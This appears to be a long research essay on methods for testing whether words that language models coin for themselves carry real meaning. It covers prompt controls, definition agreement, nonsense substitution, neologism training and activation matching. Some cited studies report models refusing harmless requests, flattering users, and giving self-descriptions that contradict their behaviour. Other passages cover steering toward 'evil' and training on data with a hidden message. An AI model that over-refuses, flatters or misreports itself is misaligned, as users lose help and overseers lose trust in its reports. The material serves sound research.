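Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, repeated one of Daras and Dimakis's examples. They had asked for a picture of two whales talking about food, and the text in that picture, used as a prompt, had produced seafood. *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* (Felton, 2022) reports that Hilton had to try several times before he got any readable letters. They were "Evve waeles", which he took to be either nonsense or a garbled "whales". He also found that adding "3D render" to some of the other phrases changed what they depicted. His best guess, quoted in Analytics India Magazine,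 was random chance, but he conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time.

The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* suggests that DALL-E 2 might have drawn birds because "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family. A made-up word can share tokens with a real one. DALL-E 2 also drew something for every string and had no way to flag a string as meaningless, so every string could appear to have a meaning.

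*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) tested the idea about fragments by building nonsense words from pieces of real ones. "Maripofarterling", which seems to combine the Spanish, Italian and German words for "butterfly", produced butterflies in both DALL-E 2 and a smaller model called DALL-E mini. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced birds in DALL-E 2 but houses in DALL-E mini. A strange string can thus have a reliable effect because it contains pieces of human words. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may be another example, and even if it isn't, its apparent meaning, "bird", is not a new concept.

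### Varying the prompt

The simplest test measures how much of a term's frequency is due to the prompt. Start with the prompt that produced the term, and change one thing at a time:

1. Drop the invitation. Remove any sentence that asks for new words and leave the rest alone.
2. Change the topic, but keep the format and length.
3. Reverse the suggested answer. If the prompt hints that the model's processing is unsteady, write a version that hints that it is steady.
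4. Paraphrase the prompt and translate it into other languages.

Researchers can also combine these changes. Two versions each of the invitation, the topic and the suggestion make eight prompts. Five paraphrases of each make 40 prompts, and running each of those 25 times gives 1,000 replies. If "shimmer" appears in 60% of the replies with the invitation and 6% of those without it, the invitation accounts for 54 percentage points, and the other changes can show where the remaining 6% comes from.

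The new topic has to fit the term's supposed meaning. When Dadfar switched the topic from self-examination to a forest, the vocabulary changed with the subject, but the forest prompt was no longer about processing. If "shimmer" means wavering between two answers, it should appear when a geometry problem has two tempting answers and be rare when a philosophical question has an obvious one.

Translation helps to separate a concept from the associations of an English word. A model that uses "shimmer" for wavering between answers should be able to label the same cases in Korean, whatever word it uses. If it can't, its use of "shimmer" probably depended mostly on the English word's associations.

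Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, show why control prompts are useful and how easily a prompt can supply vocabulary. They told seven models to create "a self-referential feedback loop" and to "focus on any focus itself", then asked what the direct subjective experience was. In the control conditions, models wrote about Roman history, wrote about consciousness as a concept, or received only the final question. Six models described an experience in 66% to 100% of runs after the self-referential prompt, and in at most 2% of runs under any control. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, did so every time even when it received only the question.

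So for most of the models, mentioning consciousness was not enough to produce these reports. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "The loop is the being", and GPT-4.1 ended its description with the single word "Focus". The prompt contained both "loop" and "focus". Berg and colleagues found that models still reported an experience when given several paraphrases of the prompt, but how often models report an experience is little evidence of why they chose these words. A prompt that described the exercise without "loop" or "focus" would test whether the models took the words from the prompt.

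Even a formatting instruction can change which word a model gives. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name things in 96 categories. When the prompt required a one-word answer, the most common painter was Picasso, with 59% of answers. Without that requirement, it was Vincent van Gogh. The most common tree was oak either way. A thousand runs of one prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt only, so it is usually better to use some of the runs to test other wordings.

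A term that disappears without the invitation may still have a meaning, since people also have concepts they never mention unless someone asks. Varying the prompt shows what makes the model write the term, but the remaining tests are needed to show whether it means anything.

### Comparing definitions

If a term has a stable meaning, the model should define it in much the same way each time. The test goes like this:

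1. Collect 20 separate conversations in which the model used the term.
2. At the end of each, ask for a one-sentence definition that doesn't contain the term.
3. Do the same for several other terms that the model used in similar conversations.
4. Have a judge who can't see the terms score how similar each pair of definitions is.

Definitions of different terms show how much agreement to expect by chance. If $S_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between definitions of one term, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between definitions of different terms, the corrected agreement is

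$$A = \frac{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{1 - S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

It is 0 if definitions of the same term are no more alike than definitions of different terms, and 1 if they are identical.

Whether a similarity score counts as high depends on the baseline. Researchers often score similarity as Lin and colleagues did for words on MoltBook, by comparing lists of numbers, with 1 as the highest score. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used such scores to argue that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher than that, because they share a topic and a format. They found that answers to one prompt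 typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

Suppose 20 definitions of "shimmer" have an average similarity of 0.78. The corrected agreement is 0.75 with a baseline of 0.11, but only 0.24 with a baseline of 0.71. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some real convergence with the stricter baseline, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

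Copies of a model can also agree closely on a meaning that isn't new, as they would for "hammer". Researchers should therefore ask other copies, which haven't seen any of the conversations, to define the word. If their definitions match the ones from the conversations, the model is probably using the dictionary sense. The definitions would differ for "lack", which Gemma used for short answers.

### Asking a fresh copy to apply the term

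A model may define a term consistently but be unable to use it. Blind identification tests whether the term separates one kind of case from another:

1. Choose five terms that the same model has used, such as "shimmer" and "loop".
2. Collect 20 cases for each, and remove the term and anything that defines it.
3. Show each case to a fresh copy of the model, with the five terms in random order, and ask which one belongs there.

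A copy that guesses at random will be right 20% of the time, and so will one that always picks "shimmer", because every term is correct equally often. The decoys should be about as common and as plausible as the right answer. The passages should not hint at the right answer, as one that mentions faint light would for "shimmer". A stricter version of the test shows the copy only the problem the model was working on when it used the term.

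Suppose that the fresh copy gets 34 of the 100 cases right. Guessing would give 20 on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$. The result is therefore

$$z = \frac{34 - 20}{4} = 3.5$$

standard errors above chance. A guesser would do this well less than once in a thousand attempts. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If they come from only a few conversations, the evidence is weaker.

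The score shows that the terms are not interchangeable, but not that the model has private knowledge of what they mean. To check this, researchers can give a second model from another company the same cases and the dictionary definitions of the five words. If the second model gets 33 right, ordinary English explains nearly all of the result. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.7, so chance could easily produce a lead of one. The first model would need about 47 correct answers to be two standard errors ahead. If its real advantage were only five percentage points, each model would need more than 700 cases for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors.

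Controls like this have already cast doubt on some apparent successes. In one experiment, researchers gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted the cases into three groups by measuring, inside the model, how strongly it held on to the correct answer. Llama 3 70B learned from examples to predict the groups, with 46% accuracy on one version of the task, which the researchers took as evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the two names, "France" and "Rome", scored 50%. Predicting the groups this accurately therefore didn't require access to the model's internals, even though the groups were defined by internal measurements.

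Other comparisons between a model and an outsider have produced conflicting results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

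Even a clear win for the first model would not establish that it detects an internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. A fresh copy might therefore recognize where it would write "shimmer" only because it has the same habits. The best second model is thus a very similar one, such as another version from the same family.

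### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

When models from three companies describe themselves with the same word, their agreement can look like independent evidence. Berg and colleagues asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe their current state in five adjectives, and found that the answers were more alike after the inward-looking prompt than in any control condition. They argue that this similarity is surprising because the models had different training data.

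The differences are small. The average similarity was 0.657 after the inward-looking prompt and 0.628 after the one about Roman history. Berg and colleagues report an extremely low probability that this was chance ($p \approx 10^{-55}$), based on 9,591 pairs of answers. But 9,591 is exactly the number of pairs that 139 answers can form. Each answer appears in 138 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, and the real uncertainty is much larger than this probability implies.

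The premise about training data is as doubtful here as in Dadfar's argument about "shimmer". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many leading models probably draw on the same large web collections, especially those derived from Common Crawl. Their designs and later training are similar too. *Artificial Hivemind* adds that models may have learned from text that other models wrote.

Parikh's results show how much models can agree when there is nothing to discover. Asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency alone doesn't explain this, because 112 of the 122 different words they gave are more common in English than "serendipity". In open models with intermediate versions, fine-tuning on example answers produced the largest single shift towards the popular choices. Models from separate companies can therefore also converge on "shimmer"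 without detecting anything.

It would be more informative if models used their words for the same cases. Suppose one model writes "shimmer" and another writes "drift", but both use their word for the same 50 problems out of 200. This would suggest that they group the problems in the same way, and shared vocabulary couldn't explain it. Researchers would still have to rule out a familiar grouping, such as hard problems.

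### Replacing the term with nonsense

A term can fit its cases perfectly and have no effect on what the model does next. To find out whether it matters, take a transcript in which the model used the term, stop it before the final answer, and prepare three versions:

1. The original text.
2. A copy with the same nonsense string in place of the term every time.
3. A copy with a different nonsense string each time.

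The tester can have the model continue each version 100 times and compare the versions on an outcome chosen in advance, such as whether the answer is correct or whether the model rechecks its work.

If replacing every occurrence of the term with the same nonsense string changes the outcome, the word's usual associations probably matter. If the outcome changes only when each occurrence gets a different string, the term works like $x$ in algebra. The letter doesn't matter, but the model has to recognize it as the same $x$ throughout. A newly coined term might well behave like this. If neither change has any effect, the model probably isn't using the term, at least for that outcome.

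Nonsense can itself be disruptive, so researchers should make the same replacements for an unimportant word in the same transcript. They should also check that the strings don't suggest a meaning. "Maripofarterling" would be a poor choice because the model may associate it with "butterfly". A random string of about the same number of tokens is safer.

The rest of the transcript can hide the effect of replacing a word. If it already contains "so the answer is 12", replacing "shimmer" will make no difference. To avoid this problem, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) deleted every sentence that declared an answer, about 3% to 11% of the words, before testing whether the reasoning helped a model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple script that replaces a chosen share of the words or tokens and records the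 random seed, so others can repeat the exact changes.

Replacing the word with a nonsense string shows whether the word matters, but not what it means. Plug-in evaluation, which replaces the word with a supposed synonym or definition, is better suited to testing its meaning.

### Signalling and listening

Blind identification and the nonsense-string test can give opposite results, and research on communication between artificial agents explains why. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages vary with what it observes or is about to do. Another agent shows positive listening if those messages change its behaviour.

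They trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which both agents exchanged messages and then chose their moves at the same time. The rewards for each combination of moves changed every round. To measure signalling, they calculated how much a message $m$ reveals about the sender's own action $a$:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

This quantity, called speaker consistency, is zero if the message doesn't help predict the action. It reached 0.51 in games with four possible moves, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

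But when Lowe and colleagues changed the messages and recalculated how likely the other agent was to choose each move, the change had practically no effect in 98% of these games. They also trained new agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. The agents' messages could not be useful, but speaker consistency was still 0.49.

The signals were a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used one network for both its move and its message, so information about the move leaked into the message. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents separate networks for moves and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.12.

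A self-descriptive term could arise in the same way. The model uses the same layers to solve a problem and to write about it, so "shimmer" might appear more often on hard problems just because difficulty affects everything the model writes. Blind identification would succeed in that case, since it measures signalling. The nonsense-string test could still show no effect, because it measures listening, with the model reading its own text.

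Listening alone isn't enough either, because the reaction has to suit the term's supposed meaning. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls listening "a relatively weak demand", since almost any reaction to a message counts. A model that becomes confused whenever it reads "shimmer" would qualify. If "shimmer" means wavering between two answers, reading it should make the model more likely to compare them. Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing for listening by blanking out the messages, because this can disrupt an agent, just as deleting illegible passages can disrupt a reasoning model.

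### Stable answers that don't predict behaviour

A model can describe itself the same way every time and still be wrong. Psychologists would call such answers reliable, because they are repeatable, but not valid, because they don't measure what they are supposed to.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary detail, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. Most were statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", which the model rated from 1 to 5. The rest described a situation and asked the model to choose one of four responses.

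The answers to the direct statements formed five broad traits. For every trait, the models' average scores in the first 15 runs correlated with those in the last 15 at 0.965 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the direct statements and the scenarios, which covered the same habits, ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.067. If both formats measured a model's real habits, the rankings should have been similar.

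Contreras also collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the five traits. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The ratings were noisy and 25 models is a small sample, but noise doesn't fully explain the low correlation, since people's ratings of the models correlated with those of AI judges at 0.51.

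Models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. This difference rests on a single statistical test, but it is a good reason to have people check at least some of the scores when an AI judge compares definitions of a coined term.

The questionnaires used ordinary words for traits that a person had chosen, so they don't test invented vocabulary directly. But they show that a model's definitions of "shimmer" could be consistent for the same reason that its questionnaire scores were stable. The model may have learned one way of talking about itself, which need not correspond to anything it does.

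Self-reports do sometimes predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire before four tasks. One measured the Big Five, the broad personality traits psychologists use to describe people. The other covered the specific behaviour in the coming task, such as how cautiously the model intended to play a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in humans, with an average correlation of 0.40 across three of the tasks. Big Five scores had almost no power to predict behaviour.

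The table shows what happened when the task moved to a new conversation, where the model could no longer see its earlier answers.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Most of the connection survived for honesty, but it disappeared for social pressure because the models behaved differently once the questionnaire was no longer in the context. They had apparently been acting on what was already in the conversation. For stereotypes, the connection was stable but negative, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive connection overall. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports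 more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

Researchers should also collect a coined term's definition in one conversation and its uses in another. If a model defines "shimmer" and then applies it in the same conversation, it may just be following the written definition. The questions should be as specific as those that worked here, such as whether the model will change its answer on a second attempt.

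## Teaching a model a new word and asking what it means

Nobody knows the right definition of a term like "shimmer", so researchers can only check whether a model's definitions agree with one another and with its behaviour. To check a definition against a known meaning, they can choose the meaning themselves, teach a model a new word for it, and then ask the model what the word means. In one such test, Gemma offered "lack" as a word for brevity.

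### Adding one word to a frozen model

Hewitt and colleagues applied this method, neologism learning, to Gemma as follows:

1. Add a token $c$ to the vocabulary, and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word such as "accurate".
2. Collect questions and add "Give me a $c$ answer" to each.
3. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and with one the model would normally give.
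4. Freeze every number in the model except the embedding of $c$.
5. Adjust that embedding until the model favours the answers that show the concept.

If $E_c$ is the new embedding, $x$ a question with the added sentence, $y^+$ the answer that shows the concept and $y^-$ the normal answer, the training looks for

$$\min_{E_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y^+, y^-)\big].$$

The simplest loss $\mathcal{L}$ just rewards a high probability for $y^+$. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with one that also uses the normal answer. In the form that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) give in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, it is

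$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_0(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right) - \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's probability before training, $p$ is its probability now, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first term falls as the model's preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$ grows during training. That preference could grow even if both answers became less likely, so the second term rewards the model for making $y^+$ itself more likely.

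Freezing the model limits where the word's meaning can come from. The new embedding enters only at the first layer, and every later calculation works as it did before, so the model must already have been able to express whatever the word comes to mean. The model may still have lacked the concept, since the new embedding may activate a combination of features that no ordinary word activates together. Freezing also makes the model's description of the word more informative. Fine-tuning the whole model could change how it describes itself in general, but here only the new embedding can have changed its answers.

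*Skill Neologisms* (2026) extends the method from styles of answer to skills, and *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the token on written definitions. A model trained on definitions might describe the word by repeating them, so training on example answers better tests whether it can work out the meaning.

### How well the words work

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts. For each one, they had a stronger model answer 700 questions, three times each, under an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". Then they tested the word on 100 other questions. If $b$ is Gemma's normal score, $t$ is the score of the training examples and $x$ is the score with the new word, the share of the gap that the word closes is

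$$G = \frac{x-b}{t-b}.$$

When the target was one-sentence answers, Gemma's responses averaged 42.9 sentences normally and 1.9 with the new word. The examples averaged 1.2, so the word closed 98% of the gap between Gemma's normal length and theirs. The table also gives results for replacing the word with a long description or a synonym based on Gemma's own account of it.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
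|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |

The first column shows that a single embedding can control a model's answers well, but not that a new word was necessary, because all seven concepts have short English descriptions. When Park and colleagues repeated the method on Mistral 7B, a new word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and the plain instruction behind the examples closed 94.8%. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, the instruction closed 85.7% of the gap and the new word closed 69.2%.

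Park and colleagues also compared the new words with fine-tuning on the same data. A new word has 4,096 adjustable numbers and their fine-tuning method has about 3.4 million, yet fine-tuning closed only 60.3% of the gap for child-friendly answers. When fine-tuned to give short answers, the model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, so its average answer was longer than the original model's. This suggests the training was badly tuned, and they say they didn't search for the best settings. The result shows that one embedding can be enough, but not that it works better than well-tuned fine-tuning.

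One of Hewitt and colleagues' later words is more interesting because its concept has no everyday name. They trained it on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. They also trained two other words with it, one for short answers and one for answers with many numbers. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers met the probability criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But 63% of the answers were also short, so Gemma may have learned partly that Gemini assigns short answers a higher probability. Hewitt and colleagues reply that only 4% of the answers were short when they asked for numbers as well. However, only 24% of those answers met the probability criterion, so brevity may still explain much of the word's success.

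### What the model says the word means

Hewitt and colleagues call a model's ordinary-language description of a newly trained word a self-verbalization. They collected these from Gemma with a twelve-question survey that asked for synonyms of the word, a description of the answers it stood for, the sentiment of the coming answer, and an instruction that would produce such an answer. Each request came in three versions, two of which added a reason, such as "I am trying to understand your behavior". The researchers wrote the first few words of each reply themselves to keep Gemma on the subject.

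Some replies were good. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", though its training had included no descriptions. Others were useless. When asked for an instruction that would produce wrong answers, Gemma once proposed playing a philosophical chatbot called Zenith.

Since a model can make up a description, Hewitt and colleagues tested each one with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word with its description. For the long descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first condensed the twelve replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words.

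The 83% probably overstates how well Gemma understood its new words. Gemma wrongly described flattering answers as "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking", but its replies were full of compliments, and Gemini's instruction told the model to begin by praising the user's intelligence. The transcripts suggest that Gemini based this instruction on the compliments rather than on Gemma's description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the same happened with the word for frequent "like". A further test could separate what Gemma says about a word from how it writes by giving Gemini only a one-word answer, or a description that Gemma has rewritten in a neutral style without the new word in its context.

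A high score can also hide a difference in meaning. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but its instruction to Gemma was to reply with a random word or a string of characters, while the examples came from an instruction to give a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer. A judge who scores only wrongness will rate gibberish at least as highly as a plausible mistake, so plug-in evaluation needs several measures, including some that the description could fail.

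### The story of "lack"

"Lack" came from an early, informal experiment with the word for one-sentence answers. When prompted for ten synonyms, Gemma described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave the pronunciation "ti-ak-o-i". The synonyms it listed were "no", "lack", "absence", "negation", "denial", "un-", "without", "not", "zero" and "void".

According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and at first took "lack" for a negative result. Then they asked an untrained Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer". It replied "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers." and ended with "Repeat." Over many questions, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. Asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, according to the post, so in that respect "lack" describes the new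 word better than the researchers' own label.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they affect a model in similar ways. "Lack" also works on Gemini, so its effect isn't a by-product of training Gemma. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, though, and may share training data, so testing another company's models would better show how general the effect is.

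The claim that the effect is "machine-only" is also untested. A person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing and write very little. Researchers could check this by giving people the same request and counting the sentences they write. They could also try the other words on Gemma's list, and unrelated nouns, to see how unusual "lack" is. The odd phrasing alone can't explain the effect, since a request for "a record answer" left Gemma's average at 42.8 sentences.

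A word also doesn't always affect a model the way its human meaning suggests. Gemma correctly gave "detailed" as a synonym for the word that produced long answers. But when the researchers asked for "a detailed answer", it wrote 733 words on average, slightly fewer than its usual 778. "Unrivaled", which doesn't mean "flattering", closed 25% of the gap for flattery. So researchers can't rely on a dictionary to predict what a word will make a model do, and a synonym that a model correctly gives for a word may not have the same effect as that word. To find out whether "shimmer" or "marinade" has an unusual effect on a model, researchers will have to use the word in prompts.

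### Echoes of the starting word

A simpler explanation for many of the odd synonyms is that they come from the word whose embedding the new word started with. The new words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unique" and "individual" for the flattery word, and "solitary", "lone" and "alone" for the "like" word. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for one-sentence answers also started as "accurate", and in one reply about it Gemma offered "an example of an 'accurate' answer, as you requested".

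Park and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Their word for short answers started with the embedding of "general". Mistral gave sensible synonyms such as "brief" and "fleeting", then added that these were similar in meaning to "Average". Training probably moves an embedding only as far as needed to change the answers, which leaves some of the old meaning in place. A strange synonym may therefore come from the starting word rather than from the concept in the examples.

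Africa and Holmes (2026) provide a control for this in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They started a new word as a copy of "thing" and trained it to stand for reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked three models what the word meant, 90 times each, and did the same with an untrained copy of "thing". The table lists the most common answers and how many times each model gave them.

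| Model | Trained word | Untrained copy of "thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4) | object (77), item (8) |
| Gemma | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) | object (90) |
| OLMo | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) | object (58), entity (27) |

OLMo mostly described the starting word. Gemma's answers had nothing to do with either "thing" or danger, and only Qwen's were partly right. Yet all three models used the word correctly at least 93% of the time when Africa and Holmes asked whether it applied to new answers, or which of two new answers it fitted better. A poor self-verbalization is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. People, too, can often use a word like "the" correctly without being able to define it.

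The models could do this because Africa and Holmes had trained the word on direct questions about which answers it applied to. In pilot tests on smaller Qwen models, they also tried training words only through requests of the form "Give me a ... answer", the form used for the seven words in Hewitt and colleagues' table. In 11 of 12 cases, the model then failed to recognize the concept reliably in new answers or to judge pairs consistently when their order changed. A model may therefore learn to follow requests that use a word without learning to identify which answers the word applies to, and the definition of a concept used here requires both. Hewitt and colleagues also found that words trained on a single request worked less well in new phrasings, closing 75% of the gap on average instead of 101%. Training on several phrasings largely fixed this.

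### When a description can be trusted

Self-verbalization works better when researchers generate many descriptions and keep those that pass a plug-in test. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried this on data with a hidden message. They told a Qwen model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they froze the model and trained 128 new embeddings on those numbers, put the embeddings where the model's instructions normally go, and asked it to repeat its instructions.

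The model often gave a generic description, such as "You are a helpful assistant". So Hu and colleagues built each description one sentence at a time. At every step, they plugged the candidates back in and kept the ones that made the number sequences most probable. Of the 20 final descriptions, 18 named the right animal. When used as instructions, the descriptions made the model name that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 5% under its default instructions.

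This is stronger evidence than Gemma's account of flattery because the training text consisted of numbers. Summarizing it couldn't have revealed a love of cats, and the right answer was known in advance. But even selected descriptions can contain invented details. One that Hu and colleagues recovered from data chosen to encourage flattery included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning that the speaker was "very judgmental about carbs". They say nobody yet understands well why models can describe trained embeddings.

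### An "evil" direction that the model called dread

A 2026 experiment used new words to check a label that people had given to a pattern inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenters prompted the model to answer the same questions in an evil way and in a normal way, then subtracted the average activations for the normal answers from those for the evil ones. They expected the resulting steering direction to represent evil. It seemed to work, since an AI judge gave the steered answers an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil.

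They then trained two new words, one on the evil answers the model had written when prompted and one on answers it had written under steering. The first word turned out to mean evil, as expected. The model's descriptions of the second were mostly of a masochistic existential dread, with evil a minor part. Answers written with the second word scored 80.21 for evil and matched the "evil" direction more closely than the steered answers did.

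To test the new label, the experimenters asked the model for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". These answers matched the direction about as well as the steered answers did, but scored only 18.71 for evil. For example, the model called power "a grim mirage" when asked how to become powerful. A text can therefore match the "evil" direction closely while containing very little evil, which the human label did not reflect. The other directions they tested had similar problems. The model described a word trained on "sycophantic" steered text mainly as warmth, with synonyms such as "smitten" and "head-over-heels".

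The evidence doesn't fully support the experimenters' conclusion that the direction stands for dread, which leads to evil when nothing prevents it. The score of 18.71 is low partly because the prompt ruled out evil, and a prompt for "evil but not dreadful" answers matched the direction almost as well. The word the model described as dread also still produced mostly evil answers. A proper plug-in evaluation would ask for dreadful answers without mentioning evil. A score near 80 would mean that dread describes the word well, while a score near 18 would mean that the model's description left out something important.

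One reader of the experiment thought it mainly showed that steering directions carry a lot of off-target content and that it is hard to train a word that a model will describe faithfully. This reader also pointed out that the evidence measures only how well each text matches a single direction, which could hide other differences. Another reader blamed the training text, arguing that real evil people mostly talk like everyone else, while the model's evil answers read like someone play-acting a villain. If so, "dread" may describe the text accurately, and "evil" was a poor label.

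The objection about the training text is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the result. The first word was trained on the original evil answers, and the model described it as evil. Melodrama in those answers should have made the model's description sound like dread too, so steering itself must have changed the emphasis.

Two other papers support the general worry about labels. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts text from models steered towards "evil" into kinds, such as sadism and wounded pride, and finds that the mix depends on the type of text used to derive the direction. In Apertus, an open model, directions taken from dialogue produced more sadism. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, so no single word could be the right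 label for it.

### Words that nobody taught

People chose the examples or the direction in all of these experiments, so none of them shows a model forming a concept unprompted. The closest thing to a spontaneous coinage was an accident. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral about its new word for child-friendly answers, it occasionally wrote "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and explained the latter as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new token. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues' Gemma, Mistral was allowed to write its token, but it had hardly any training in doing so. Even if "Poornessily" means "simply", the concept came from the training examples.

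The method could still help with words that models coin themselves. Researchers could collect passages in which a model wrote "shimmer", delete the word, and train a new token on them, using similar passages that never contained "shimmer" as a contrast. If requests using the new token then had the same effects on several measures as requests using "shimmer", the word would have a use that the rest of the text reflects. Researchers should repeat the training from several starting words, because a definition that changes with the starting word, such as from "object" to "solitary", is very little evidence of what "shimmer" means.

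## Matching self-descriptive words to a model's activations

If a model's self-descriptive words, such as "loop" and "shimmer", describe its processing, they should appear when that processing has a particular property. Researchers can look for that property in an open model's activations, as Dadfar did for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B.

### A thousand observations in one run

In the prompt about the question "what are you?", Dadfar calls each of the 1,000 observations a "pull". The neutral version includes the lines "Something activates. Or nothing does. Examine that," just before the invitation to invent vocabulary. At the end, the model gives one word that captures what happened, or no word. In the deflationary version, Dadfar tells the model that it has no inner life. The model writes everything in a single reply of about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens.

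Dadfar reasons that a model can't keep up its trained, conversational answers for this long, so what it writes after them is more revealing. In one run, Llama began with "Cerebral Hiccup", moved on to "Meta-Attention Resonance", and finished with "silence". A long reply also gives a model more time to start repeating itself.

At every token, Dadfar recorded the activations at one early layer (layer 5 of 80 in Llama, layer 8 in Qwen) and calculated their norm, which is the length of the list treated as an arrow. If $n_t = \lVert h_t \rVert$ is the norm at token $t$, the main measures for a run are:

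- autocorrelation, the correlation between $n_t$ and $n_{t-1}$
- peak size, the largest $n_t$
- variability, the standard deviation of $n_t$
- slow fluctuation, or how strongly $n_t$ rises and falls over long stretches of the run.

Dadfar then counted the words in each run that belonged to certain groups of related words. The "loop" group, for example, includes "recursive", "circular" and "iteration". Dadfar tested whether runs with more of these words also scored higher on a particular measure.

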